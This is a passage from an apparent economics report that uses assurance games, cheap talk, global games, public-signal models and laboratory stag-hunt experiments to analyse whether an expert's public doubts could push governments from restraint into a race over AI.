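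Both sides must be below that threshold. If the first state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the second is bad, it races out of fear. A normal second state foresees this and races too, even if everyone knows that the first state is normal.

Baliga and Sjöström find that fear can't spread if everyone knows one state's preferences, so openness by one side can be enough to prevent it when hawks are rare. In the example with 1 per cent hawks and an even spread of costs up to 6, almost 98 per cent of states have a cost above about 0.13. If everyone knows that one state's cost is above that level, there is an equilibrium in which that state restrains itself and its rival does too, unless the rival is a hawk.

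*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) examines how much uncertainty it takes to leave a single equilibrium. If the two states' costs are independent and evenly spread, a range of costs wider than d − μ, which is 4 in the first example, is enough. If each government knew instead that the other's cost was between 2 and 4, it could rule out that the other was a hawk or a dove, and mutual restraint and mutual arming would both be equilibria. In this model, expectations can affect the outcome most when rivals know each other's costs fairly well.

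The same paper considers two states, where everyone knows that one tends to be more hostile than the other. The less hostile state faces the greater threat, so it will arm at a level of hostility that would not lead its rival to arm. In a game of chicken, by contrast, fear of a hawk makes weaker states back down, which encourages tougher ones to be aggressive.

### Whether promises carry information

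Talking may not be enough for two peaceful governments to escape the trap. Robert Aumann made this objection in 1990, using an example that Charness (2000) discusses in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. Two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Cooperation is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 7/8 sure that the other will cooperate.

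A player who intends to play safe still wants the other to cooperate, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would promise to cooperate whatever she planned to do, so Aumann concluded that such a promise "conveys no information about what the players will do". This argument helped persuade Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance as a criterion. It also applies to the earlier example of restraint and racing, where a racing state does better if its rival holds back.

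Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted that this argument had force but suspected that talk would work anyway. Farrell thought it mattered whether a player chose her action before or after sending her message. If she has already decided to play safe, her promise to cooperate is worthless. If she hasn't decided yet and expects the other player to believe her, she does best to keep the promise, because cooperating brings 9 and playing safe brings 8. By this reasoning, Aumann's objection is strong when a government already has a secret programme and weaker when it is still choosing its policy.

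Baliga and Sjöström find another way in which talk can be informative. They begin with a case in which everyone would arm without communication, and let both states say "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same time before they act. This is cheap talk, since the messages cost nothing and bind nobody. If the tougher states said "Hawk" and the rest said "Dove", rivals would arm against anyone who said "Hawk", and tough states would do better to pose as doves. In the equilibrium that does work, the states fall into three groups:

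- Very tough states, including all the true hawks, say "Dove" and then arm.
- Fairly tough states say "Hawk". They restrain themselves if the rival also says "Hawk", and arm otherwise.
- Peaceable states say "Dove". They restrain themselves if the rival also says "Dove", and arm otherwise.

Fairly tough states say "Hawk" because they care most about matching what their rival does, and saying it lets them know what that will be. A rival that also said "Hawk" will hold back, and one that said "Dove" will arm. Saying "Dove" would make the rival more likely to hold back, but a fairly tough state would then have to either risk being unarmed against a very tough one or arm against everybody. Very tough states will arm whatever the rival does, so they say "Dove" to make the rival most likely to hold back. Two states that both say "Hawk" can therefore safely hold back, because each has shown that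 it isn't very tough.

In the example where 1 per cent of states are hawks, the highest cost is 6 and d is 7, their equations show that the fairly tough states are those with costs between about 0.99 and 1.28. A state with a cost of 1.1 expects to lose 1.047 if it says "Hawk", 1.053 if it says "Dove" and arms, and 1.206 if it says "Dove" and restrains itself.

Talk also makes the peaceable states less afraid. When both sides say "Dove", each knows that the other isn't fairly tough. Fear of the very tough states can no longer spread through that middle group, and the peaceable ones are willing to take the risk of restraint. In the same example, without talk both states always arm. With talk, the chance of mutual restraint depends on how rare hawks are:

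| Share of true hawks | Chance that both states restrain themselves after talking |
|---|---|
| 1% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 95% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that this chance approaches certainty as hawks become rarer. With these payoffs, however, hawks must be very rare before talk almost removes the arms race. If hawks are common, nothing a rival says can persuade a coordination type to trust it.

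Aumann's point also remains partly true, because the most aggressive states make the same promise as the most peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's but didn't intend to keep to it. They also cite Ronald Reagan, who took a hawkish line by calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

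Whether talking helps also depends on expectations. There is always another equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says and both arm as before. Messages reduce the danger only if the two governments already share an understanding of what the messages mean.

### Reassurance by taking small risks

A government can also show its intentions by taking a risk that an aggressive one would avoid. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a model of this, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Each state is either benign or hostile, and knows only its own type. Both types lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only a hostile state would rather exploit its rival than cooperate with it:

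| | Both cooperate (R) | Defect alone (T) | Both defect (P) | Cooperate alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other state is benign. In a single round, a benign state needs trust of at least one half to cooperate. Kydd adds an earlier round with different stakes. If only benign states cooperate in the first round, each side learns whether the other is benign before the second. A benign state with low trust may therefore still cooperate at first, risking a small loss for the chance of a cooperative partner when more is at stake.

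The stakes of the first round have to be right. If they are too low, hostile states will cooperate as well, in order to exploit their rivals later. If they are too high, benign states won't take the risk. Let t be the level of trust, below one half, and let α be the first-round stakes as a fraction of those in the second. With the payoffs above, the first round separates the two types if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

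If trust is 20 per cent, the first round should be worth between 40 and 67 per cent of the second. If trust is 10 per cent, the range is only 20 to 25 per cent. In Kydd's model, benign states can always find suitable stakes, however little they trust each other at first. But the range is very narrow when trust is low, and governments unsure of each other's payoffs could easily miss it. This gives some support to the sceptics Yoder and Haynes call offensive realists, who think the right conditions for reassurance are rare.

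Kydd's model also has an equilibrium in which everybody defects in both rounds. He sets it aside as unrealistic, arguing that benign states with enough trust would choose the more profitable outcome. But critics of public pessimism are asking whether they would. If each government expects the other to defect whatever happens in the first round, neither gains anything by offering reassurance.

Jervis anticipated part of Kydd's argument when he recommended breaking a large transaction into smaller ones, so that each side could see whether the other had cooperated before risking more. He also noted that a state can wait to see what its rival does, instead of acting out of fear, if it would lose little from being exploited.

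Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how much it matters whether one state moves first and the other can see what it did. A bad state never restrains itself in their model, so a normal rival that sees restraint knows the first state is normal and restrains itself too. With payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0, the first state gets 10 for restraint if its rival is normal and 0 if it is bad, while racing brings 4 either way. It therefore restrains itself if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to be normal, compared with 57 per cent when the two choose at the same time. Above 40 per cent, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the rival would mistake restraint for racing 10 per cent of the time and race in response, the threshold rises to 44 per cent.

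Such mistakes do more harm over many rounds. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that two normal states eventually learn to trust each other if both know when one has misread the other. If a state doesn't know that its rival has misread it, it may take the rival's response for unprovoked aggression, and the conflict can last indefinitely. They also find that tragic spirals between states that want only security can be common in repeated dealings even when misreadings are very rare, whereas Kydd had argued that few conflicts are of this kind.

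### When governments have slightly different information

In the models of Kydd and of Baliga and Sjöström, each state is uncertain about the kind of rival it faces. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that very small errors in what players know about their shared circumstances can also leave only one equilibrium. In their model, which began the literature on "global games", each player receives a slightly inaccurate private report about the payoffs. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium.

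Suppose two governments receive separate intelligence reports on how much there is to gain from racing. Some possible reports would make racing the best choice whatever the rival did, and others would make restraint the best choice. Somewhere between them is a report at which a government switches from restraint to racing. A government that receives exactly that report thinks its rival's report is equally likely to be more or less favourable to racing, so it sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival will restrain itself. Since the government must be indifferent between racing and restraint at the switching point, the threshold belief there must also be one half.

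Both governments race if the threshold is above one half and restrain themselves if it is below. With payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0, the threshold is 4/7, so they race, even though mutual restraint would be an equilibrium if both knew the payoffs exactly. The inspections in the earlier example lower the threshold to 0.4, so with them both governments would restrain themselves.

Baliga and Sjöström doubt that this model fits many real conflicts. When the errors are tiny, each government is almost certain of its rival's payoffs, but leaders are often very unsure what a rival would gain or lose from a conflict. Baliga and Sjöström's own approach allows for large uncertainty. They find that an assurance game can have a single equilibrium if the differences between states are large and independent, or if the states' private information is closely related.

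Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel use the global games approach in *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010) to separate the temptation to attack from the fear of being attacked. When both sides know the payoffs exactly, mutual restraint is an equilibrium as long as neither would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. In this version of the model, more weapons always make peace easier to sustain. When the two sides have different information, the fear of being attacked matters too, and more weapons can make peace easier or harder to sustain.

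In a global game, pessimism alone can't defeat an agreement with a threshold below one half, because both governments know that restraint is the safer choice. But news about the payoffs can defeat it. If both governments learned that inspections would raise the payoff for restraining alone to only 0.5, instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 40 to 54 per cent and both would race. An expert who correctly warned that the inspections were weak could therefore change the outcome without suggesting that either government intended to cheat.

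## What a public doubt from an expert does in theory

An expert who is pessimistic about limits on AI may mean that the other side will cheat, that inspectors could not detect cheating, or that the governments will never sign a treaty. These claims affect a government's choice in different ways. Whether any of them could lead it to race instead of holding back depends on what it already believes and on who else hears the claim.

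### Three kinds of doubt

A warning that the rival will cheat is about the rival's motives or plans. In the assurance game, it lowers p, a government's estimate of the chance that the other side will restrain itself, but does not change the payoffs.

A warning that inspectors would miss cheating concerns the payoffs. In the earlier example of weak inspections, such a warning raised the threshold belief from 40 to 54 per cent. Undetected cheating may also bring a larger payoff, and if the payoff for racing alone rises from 7 to 8 as well, the threshold becomes 64 per cent. Both governments hear the warning and learn that they could cheat safely, so each may also have reason to trust the other less.

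A prediction that the governments will sign no treaty is a forecast of their own choices. If the expert based it on facts about motives or inspections that the governments don't know, it works like the other two warnings. But if the governments already know everything the expert knows, they learn nothing from the forecast about motives or payoffs, and it can affect them only if each takes it as a clue to what the other will do. Economists call a public event of this kind a sunspot. Like Schelling's focal points, a sunspot can only move states from one equilibrium to another.

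Real forecasts usually mix these claims. Baliga and Sjöström recall Thucydides's account of how diplomats from Corcyra persuaded Athens to help them against Corinth, an ally of Sparta. The diplomats' decisive argument was that war with Sparta was coming anyway. They supported this forecast with a claim about motives, that the Spartans feared Athens and were already preparing to fight.

### How far one doubt moves a belief

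Suppose an expert who studies the rival voices a doubt 60 per cent of the time if the rival is going to race and 40 per cent of the time if it is going to restrain itself. A doubt is then 1.5 times as likely if the rival is going to race, so by Bayes' rule a government that hears one should divide its odds on the rival's restraint by 1.5. If it hears no doubt from an expert who was free to voice one, it should multiply those odds by 1.5.

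A government that starts at 65 per cent has odds of 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.86. After a doubt the odds are 1.24, which is a probability of 55 per cent. With a threshold of 4/7, or 57 per cent, the results are:

| Estimate before | After a doubt | After no doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40%, races | 60%, restrains |
| 65% | 55%, races | 74%, restrains |
| 90% | 86%, restrains | 93%, restrains |

The doubt changes the choice of the government that began at 65 per cent, but not of the one that began at 90. A doubt of this strength moves a government from restraint to racing only if its estimate was between 57 and 67 per cent. A government at 90 per cent would need to hear five such doubts, and they would have to be independent, because doubts from five experts who had all read the same report would count for little more than one.

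The government that began at 50 per cent would have raced, but it restrains itself if the expert raises no doubt. An expert whose doubts carry weight can therefore also reassure a government by not raising any.

If the rival can still change its plans, a mistaken doubt can become true, as the false report did in the earlier example. If two governments both intend to restrain themselves and both start at 65 per cent, doubts from experts in each country about the other would lower both to 55 per cent, and both would race.

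### An outsider who wants a confrontation

Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, ask what someone who wants a confrontation could achieve just by commenting on a rival's intentions. They add an outsider to their conflict game, in which two states, A and B, choose whether to arm and each knows only its own cost of arming. The outsider knows A's cost but not B's. Before the states choose, the outsider makes a public statement that costs nothing. Everyone knows the outsider's aims. A hawkish outsider wants A to arm, a dovish one wants A not to, and both would prefer B not to arm.

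Even a known hawk can influence what states do if, as in the assurance game, each state is more inclined to arm when it expects the other to. Baliga and Sjöström call such actions strategic complements. A provocative statement then hurts the hawk by making B more likely to arm, so the hawk will make one only if it also leads A to arm when A would otherwise have held back. If A is very tough it will arm anyway, and if A is very peaceful it won't arm even after a provocation. So when B hears a provocation, it infers that A is somewhere in between and is about to arm. B therefore arms too, unless it is a dove that never does. A learns nothing about itself from the statement, but it arms because it can see that B is now likely to.

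Take the costs used earlier, evenly spread from 0 to 6, with a gain of 1 from arming against an unarmed rival and a loss of 5 from being unarmed against an armed one. The equations of the model then give these chances:

| | No outsider | Hawk stays quiet | Hawk provokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A arms | 50% | 68% | 100% |
| B arms | 50% | 62% | 83% |
| Both restrain themselves | 25% | 12% | 0% |

The hawk provokes only when A's cost is between about 3.5 and 4.3, which happens 14 per cent of the time. Over all cases, the chance that both states restrain themselves falls from 25 to 11 per cent. Much of the damage happens when the hawk stays quiet, because B then knows that A is not one of the fairly peaceful states the hawk would have provoked, and so is more likely to be tough. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue.

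A dovish outsider can't undo the harm in this game. The dove wants both states to show restraint, so it would make the most calming statement available whatever A's cost was, and B couldn't learn from it whether A was tough or peaceful. The hawk's statements do inform B, because the hawk wants A to arm and B not to, and these conflicting aims make it worth speaking only in some cases.

The pattern reverses when actions are strategic substitutes, as in chicken, where a state is less inclined to arm if it expects the other to. An aggressive B would make A back down, so a hawk would always choose the words that make B least aggressive, and therefore has no influence. A dove can have influence because it will accept a more aggressive B in exchange for restraint by A. Baliga and Sjöström describe a peace rally in country A that makes B more aggressive and thereby frightens A into restraint. The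 rally makes every type of A worse off and every type of B better off. The model does not establish in general whether peace becomes more likely.

The basic model always has an equilibrium in which the two states ignore the outsider. But neither state gains by ignoring a provocation if it expects the other to react. If B's leader gains enough popularity at home by standing up to a provocation, the equilibrium in which both states ignore it can disappear.

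The model fits a hawkish official or lobbyist with inside knowledge of the home government better than it fits an independent researcher. A researcher who reports the evidence honestly will sometimes be reassuring and sometimes not, so governments can learn from either report, and the result that only hawks are heard no longer follows. When the hawk may have no inside knowledge, silence is less alarming and leads to less conflict, but hawks who do have inside knowledge provoke more often.

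### Why publicity matters

An expert's doubt is equally good evidence about a rival whether a government hears it in a confidential briefing or reads it on the front page of a newspaper. But the government has reason to think about how the rival will respond to the doubt only if it is public.

Suppose a government thinks a published doubt is worthless. It expects its rival to race if the rival takes the doubt seriously, and sees a 65 per cent chance that the rival will restrain itself if it doesn't. The government should then race if it sees more than about a 12 per cent chance that the rival takes the doubt seriously, because the overall chance of restraint falls below about 57 per cent (0.65 × 0.88). If the government had started with a 90 per cent chance of restraint instead of 65, it would race only above about 37 per cent. A doubt that neither government believes can therefore start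 a race if each suspects that the other might believe it.

Morris and Shin measure the extra influence of public information in a model with many participants. Each wants an action that suits the facts, but also wants to be close to what the others do. The weight on being close to the others is r, between 0 and 1. Everyone sees a public signal y with precision α, and each participant also sees a private signal x with precision β. Precision here means one divided by the variance of the signal's error. The best action is

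(αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β),

so the public signal gets a weight of

α / (α + (1 − r)β).

In a simple example, governments choose how strictly to limit AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. A government's own analysts tell it that the facts justify an 8, while a published expert assessment gives a 4, and the two are equally precise. A government that cares only about the facts chooses 6. At an r of 0.5, the published assessment gets two-thirds of the weight and the government chooses 5.3. At an r of 0.8, the assessment gets 83 per cent of the weight and the government chooses 4.7. In all three cases, the government's best estimate of what the facts justify is 6.

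The government moves towards 4 because of its second-order beliefs. Since its best estimate is 6, it expects other governments' analysts to report about 6 on average. Those governments also see the published 4, so it expects them to settle on estimates of about 5 and to think that everyone else's estimates average 4.5. Each further step of this reasoning brings the figure closer to 4, because the published assessment is the one thing that everybody knows everybody has seen.

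An error in a public signal therefore spreads into everyone's actions, and Morris and Shin found that more precise public information can sometimes leave participants worse off. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with nearly the same title, replied that this is very unlikely. In their model, a little more precision does harm only if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right side is never more than 1/8, which it reaches when r is 3/4, so the condition holds only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as each participant's private one. Svensson was writing about central banks, which spend far more on economic data than any private firm, and he considered even equal precision a conservative assumption. In their published reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong called his comment an important contribution and took the dispute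 to be about how large the effect is in practice.

Svensson's argument is strong for central banks but weaker for an academic commenting on a foreign government's secret AI programme, because intelligence agencies' information could easily be more than eight times as precise as the academic's. The argument also concerns whether public information is harmful on balance, and it doesn't change the formula for how much weight people give that information. When r is 3/4, a public signal one-eighth as precise as a private one gets a weight of 1/3, although its precision justifies only 1/9. In games of strategic substitutes, participants want to avoid acting alike, so the bias reverses and they rely too heavily on their private information.

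### When public signals bring back more than one equilibrium

In the global games of the previous section, governments with slightly different private reports had only one equilibrium, so a forecast couldn't move them to another. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that a sufficiently precise public signal can restore the others. In their example, put in terms of AI, racing pays 0 whatever the rival does. Restraint pays θ if the rival restrains itself too and θ − 1 if it doesn't, so a higher θ makes restraint more attractive. Each government sees a private estimate of θ with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and both see a published estimate with a typical error of τ. There is a single equilibrium whatever the published estimate is if

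(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

If the left side is larger than 2π (about 6.3), some published estimates leave more than one equilibrium. This is more likely when public information is better, because each government then has a good idea of what the other has concluded, and less likely when private information is better. If τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the left side is about 3.5, well below 2π. If σ is also 0.2, the left side is 16.7, and with a published estimate of 0.5 the governments could settle on either restraint or racing.

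Even when there is only one equilibrium, a published estimate can have a large effect. With τ at 0.2 and σ at 0.1, a government that sees a published estimate of 0.5 restrains itself if its own overall estimate of θ is above 0.5. If the published estimate falls to 0.4, the government restrains itself only if its overall estimate is above about 0.73. To reach that threshold, its private report would have to rise from 0.50 to 0.81. A rise of 0.025 would be enough to keep its overall estimate unchanged, and the rest is needed because the government has become more pessimistic about what its rival will do.

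This condition would be hard to check for real governments, since nobody can easily measure the precision of an intelligence service or a research community. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) acknowledges a similar criticism, that we may not know what the signals correspond to in real life. It also notes that public information that arises within the game, such as a market price, can bring back multiple equilibria. Published commentary on what governments are already doing might have the same effect.

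Readers may also be unsure how good an expert's information is. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) finds that such uncertainty leads more players to choose an action whose payoff is constant, which in the stag hunt is chasing the hare. If the payoff from racing depends less on the rival than the payoff from cooperating does, a warning of doubtful quality could therefore damage cooperation more than one that everyone knows is imprecise.

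### Forecasts that can be correct at more than one value

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the behaviour it described and so prove wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how economists later answered him. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguished private forecasts, which nobody else hears, from public ones, which can alter events. Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in his work on election polls the same year, showed that a public forecast can allow for its own effect and still come true.

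Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if ŷ = R(ŷ). On a graph of outcomes against forecasts, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The curve R begins on or above the diagonal at 0 and ends on or below it at 1, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal. There is then at least one correct forecast, and there may be several.

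Suppose 100 countries are considering limits on AI. Twenty will restrain themselves whatever the others do, and 20 will race whatever the others do. The other 60 will restrain themselves if they expect enough company, and the share they require is evenly spread between 40 and 60 per cent. If every country believes the published forecast, these are the results:

| Forecast share that restrains | Actual share that restrains |
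|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 45% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% |

An expert who forecast either 20 or 80 per cent would be right. A forecast of 50 per cent would also be right, but a small error in either direction would change the outcome by more than the error itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a forecaster to be accurate: learning how things stand and steering them towards the forecast. An expert who correctly forecast 20 per cent could have done either, and the outcome wouldn't show which.

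The effect of a forecast depends heavily on whether countries believe it. Suppose they all expected 80 per cent of countries to restrain themselves, then heard a forecast of 20 per cent. If they give the forecast a quarter of the weight in their new expectation, they expect 65 per cent, and 80 per cent still restrain themselves. The forecast comes true only if they give it at least two-thirds of the weight. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reaches a similar conclusion about people he calls "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. For them, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility. When a group also includes many "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, the main obstacle is working out the right forecast.

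A forecast can also influence events without coming true. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an outcome whose probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If an agreement has an 80 per cent chance of success and a forecast of 20 per cent moves it 30 per cent of the way, the chance falls to 62 per cent. The forecast does harm but is still wrong, and only a forecast of 80 per cent would have been correct.

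The requirement that R has no jumps is a serious limitation when there are only two states. Suppose two identical governments with a threshold of 4/7 fully believed a public forecast of the chance of restraint. Both would race if the forecast were 50 per cent and restrain themselves if it were 60, and forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent would both come true. In a game of chicken with a threshold of 2/3, both would race if the forecast were above 2/3 and restrain themselves if it were below, so any forecast except 2/3 would be wrong. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's view that the smooth reactions Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumed are rare in social life. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster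 uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Why a doubt may change nothing

Governments may discount an expert who doubts every agreement, or one whose funding or politics makes doubt convenient. A warning is no evidence if the expert would have given it whether or not the rival was going to race. If the warning is only 1.1 times as likely when the rival will race as when it will hold back, it lowers the estimated chance of the rival holding back from 65 per cent to 63, which is still above the threshold.

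Governments may also know more than the expert. An intelligence agency that has already seen the evidence behind a doubt shouldn't count that evidence again when the expert voices the doubt. In Morris and Shin's model with r at 0.5, a public signal one-tenth as precise as a private one gets a weight of about 17 per cent, nearly twice the 9 per cent that its precision alone would justify, but the private signal still gets about 83 per cent.

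A warning may prevent what it predicts. Suppose an expert's doubt lowers a government's estimate from 65 to 55 per cent, and the government responds by negotiating the inspections that reduce the threshold to 40 per cent. The government then trusts its rival less but has a stronger reason to restrain itself. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* also gives a formula for forecasts that push an outcome away from certainty. Under that formula, if an agreement has a 20 per cent chance of success, announcing a 10 per cent chance raises the true chance to 39 per cent. The formula is only an illustration, and the effect depends on governments having the time and means to act on the warning.

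Inspections can also backfire. Baliga and Sjöström describe a small country that doesn't know why a major power might attack it. A fearful power would attack if it thought the country had dangerous weapons, and a greedy one would attack if it thought the country had none. By hiding whether it has the weapons, the small country may be able to deter the greedy power without alarming the fearful one too much. If inspectors reveal the truth, one of the two kinds of power would attack. A warning that leads to better inspections is therefore more helpful when rivals are afraid of each other than when one of them is looking for weakness.

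Historical evidence seldom shows whether a doubt affected the outcome. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) lists economists who think that self-fulfilling expectations can cause currency crises, debt crises and freezes in lending. It also quotes Paul Krugman's objection that the currency crises of the 1990s supported this idea less than some researchers claimed. He thought it would generally be very hard to tell a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable.

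### The cost of false confidence

Experts could also do harm by keeping their doubts to themselves. Suppose the real chance of the rival's restraint is 40 per cent, but reassuring experts persuade a government that it is 65 per cent. The government restrains itself and gets 4 on average, when racing would have brought 5.2. If the rival races, the government gets 0 instead of 4. If a mistaken doubt leads both governments to race, each gets 4 instead of 10. In this example the mistaken doubt does more damage, a loss of 6 for each government compared with a loss of 4 for one, but only if both would have restrained themselves without it.

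Silence also stops reassuring governments once they know that experts suppress their doubts. When an expert who was free to voice a doubt had none, the government that began at 50 per cent raised its estimate to 60 and restrained itself. If it knew that the expert would have stayed silent in any case, its estimate would stay at 50 and it would race. Suppressing doubts would therefore protect the agreement if the government began at 65 per cent, where a doubt would have led it to race, but would destroy the agreement if it began at 50. Murayama (2025) finds a related problem in networks where a few central members have many connections. A member at the edge may withhold a signal for fear that the central members would overreact, and the whole group can lose a great deal as a result.

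### When tipping is possible

An expert's public doubt that a rival will hold back can lead a government to switch from restraint to racing in an assurance game, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken.

The government must also be close enough to its threshold for the strength of the doubt. Let L be the number of times more likely the expert is to voice the doubt if the rival will race than if it will restrain itself. A doubt that provides evidence only about the rival's plans tips the government if

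p/(1 − p) > p\*/(1 − p\*) > p/((1 − p)L).

With a threshold of 4/7 and an L of 1.5, governments with estimates between 57 and 67 per cent are at risk. The range extends to 80 per cent at an L of 3 and to 93 per cent at an L of 10, though only an expert with very good access to the rival's plans could provide evidence as strong as an L of 10. A warning about inspections can instead tip a government by raising the threshold, p\*, above the government's unchanged estimate.

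A forecast that contains no new evidence can affect what governments do only if it is public. Either several outcomes must also be possible, so that governments can use the forecast to choose between them, or each government must think the other is likely enough to act on it. In either case, the expert has to be right only about how governments will react.

Finally, the governments must commit before anyone can answer the doubt. If they can wait, or try a small step first, a rival that means to restrain itself has a chance to show it, and negotiators have time to improve the inspections. The danger is greatest when a state that waits could fall too far behind to catch up, because it then has to act on its first estimate.

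## Laboratory games of trust and public messages

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play stag hunts and conflict games against each other. Unlike researchers who study governments, the experimenters can set the payoffs and show a public message to some groups but not others. Because they set the payoffs, nobody can dispute which game the players face.

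### Large groups and fixed pairs

In an experiment that John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published in 1990, undergraduates at Texas A&M University played a stag hunt in groups of 14 to 16. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Players earned more when the lowest effort in the group was higher, but each paid for her own effort. These are some of the payoffs for one round, in dollars:

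| | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses 7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **Player chooses 4** | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **Player chooses 1** | – | – | 0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7. A player who expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1 should choose 7 if she thinks there is at least an even chance that all of them will choose 7. In a pair, this means the other player must be at least 50 per cent likely to choose 7. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must be at least about 95 per cent likely to do so.

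Efforts varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of players were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free in some groups, so that choosing the highest effort, 7, could never reduce a player's payoff, and 96 per cent of players chose it by the fifth round. When the original payoffs returned, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. The players had evidently understood the game, but their recent, almost perfect cooperation did not sustain their trust once cooperation was risky again.

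Pairs did much better with the same payoffs, as long as the partners stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90 per cent of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend. Crawford thinks that only the players in fixed pairs tried to influence what their partners would do later.

In a second set of experiments, payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so a few low-effort players did little damage. Almost every group settled at its first-round median, whether that was high or low. An AI agreement that can survive a few defectors resembles this game, so early expectations about it, including any that experts created, could last a long time. Early confidence would do little to protect an agreement that collapses as soon as any state races, which is closer to the game where payoffs depend on the lowest effort.

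### How payoffs affect cooperation

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, varied the payoffs of a two-player stag hunt. In their main treatment, 70 undergraduates at Brown University played 16 versions at once, with a new partner in each of 15 rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 90 and mutual safe play 60. The payoff for playing safe against a cooperator (T) and the payoff for cooperating alone (S) differed between versions. With S at 20, these were the results:

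| T | Threshold belief | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 89% | 39% | 11% |
| 65 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 45 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 25 | 38% | 73% | 91% |

New players responded only moderately to the payoffs, but their response grew with experience. Risk dominance predicted their choices imperfectly. With T at 45, cooperation was risk-dominant, but only 40 per cent of players were still choosing it at the end.

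The threshold didn't fully explain cooperation either. Half of the players cooperated in the last round when T was 85 and S was 40, which puts the threshold at 80 per cent. Only 19 per cent cooperated when T was 45 and S was 10, although the threshold was lower, at 53 per cent. A player who cooperates alone loses 50 points when S is 10 and 20 when S is 40, and the size of that loss seems to have mattered more than the threshold.

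On this scale, the earlier payoffs for restraint and racing, 10, 7, 4 and 0, become 90, 75, 60 and 40. Dal Bó and colleagues tested two similar games, both with S at 40. In the last round, 84 per cent of players cooperated when T was 65, and 50 per cent did when T was 85. T is 75 in the earlier example, so most students would probably cooperate there, even though racing is risk-dominant and the global games model predicts a race.

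Identical payoffs could also lead to opposite outcomes. With T at 25 and S at 10, cooperation rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another. Dal Bó and colleagues found the same pattern in combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments. In games where playing safe was risk-dominant, some sessions reached full cooperation by the eighth round and others had none. Since the payoffs were the same, the difference must have come from who took part and how they expected each other to play.

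Cooperation also depended on the setting. When other students played only the version with T at 65 and S at 20, they cooperated at high rates, compared with 20 per cent among those who played 16 versions at once. Laboratory percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people would cooperate elsewhere, even in a game with the same payoffs.

### Promises between players

Aumann's objection to promises was that a player who intended to play safe would promise to cooperate anyway. Charness tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, almost all of them students. In the treatments with messages, one player in each pair marked her intended action on a slip of paper. Players got 90 each if both cooperated and 70 each if both played safe. If only one cooperated, the player who played safe got 80 and the cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. These payoffs give threshold beliefs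 of 2/3, 5/6 and 7/8. In a separate prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected against a cooperator got 120.

| | Senders who promised to cooperate | Choices to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 35% | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before action | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action before message | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before action | 79% | 10% | 2% |

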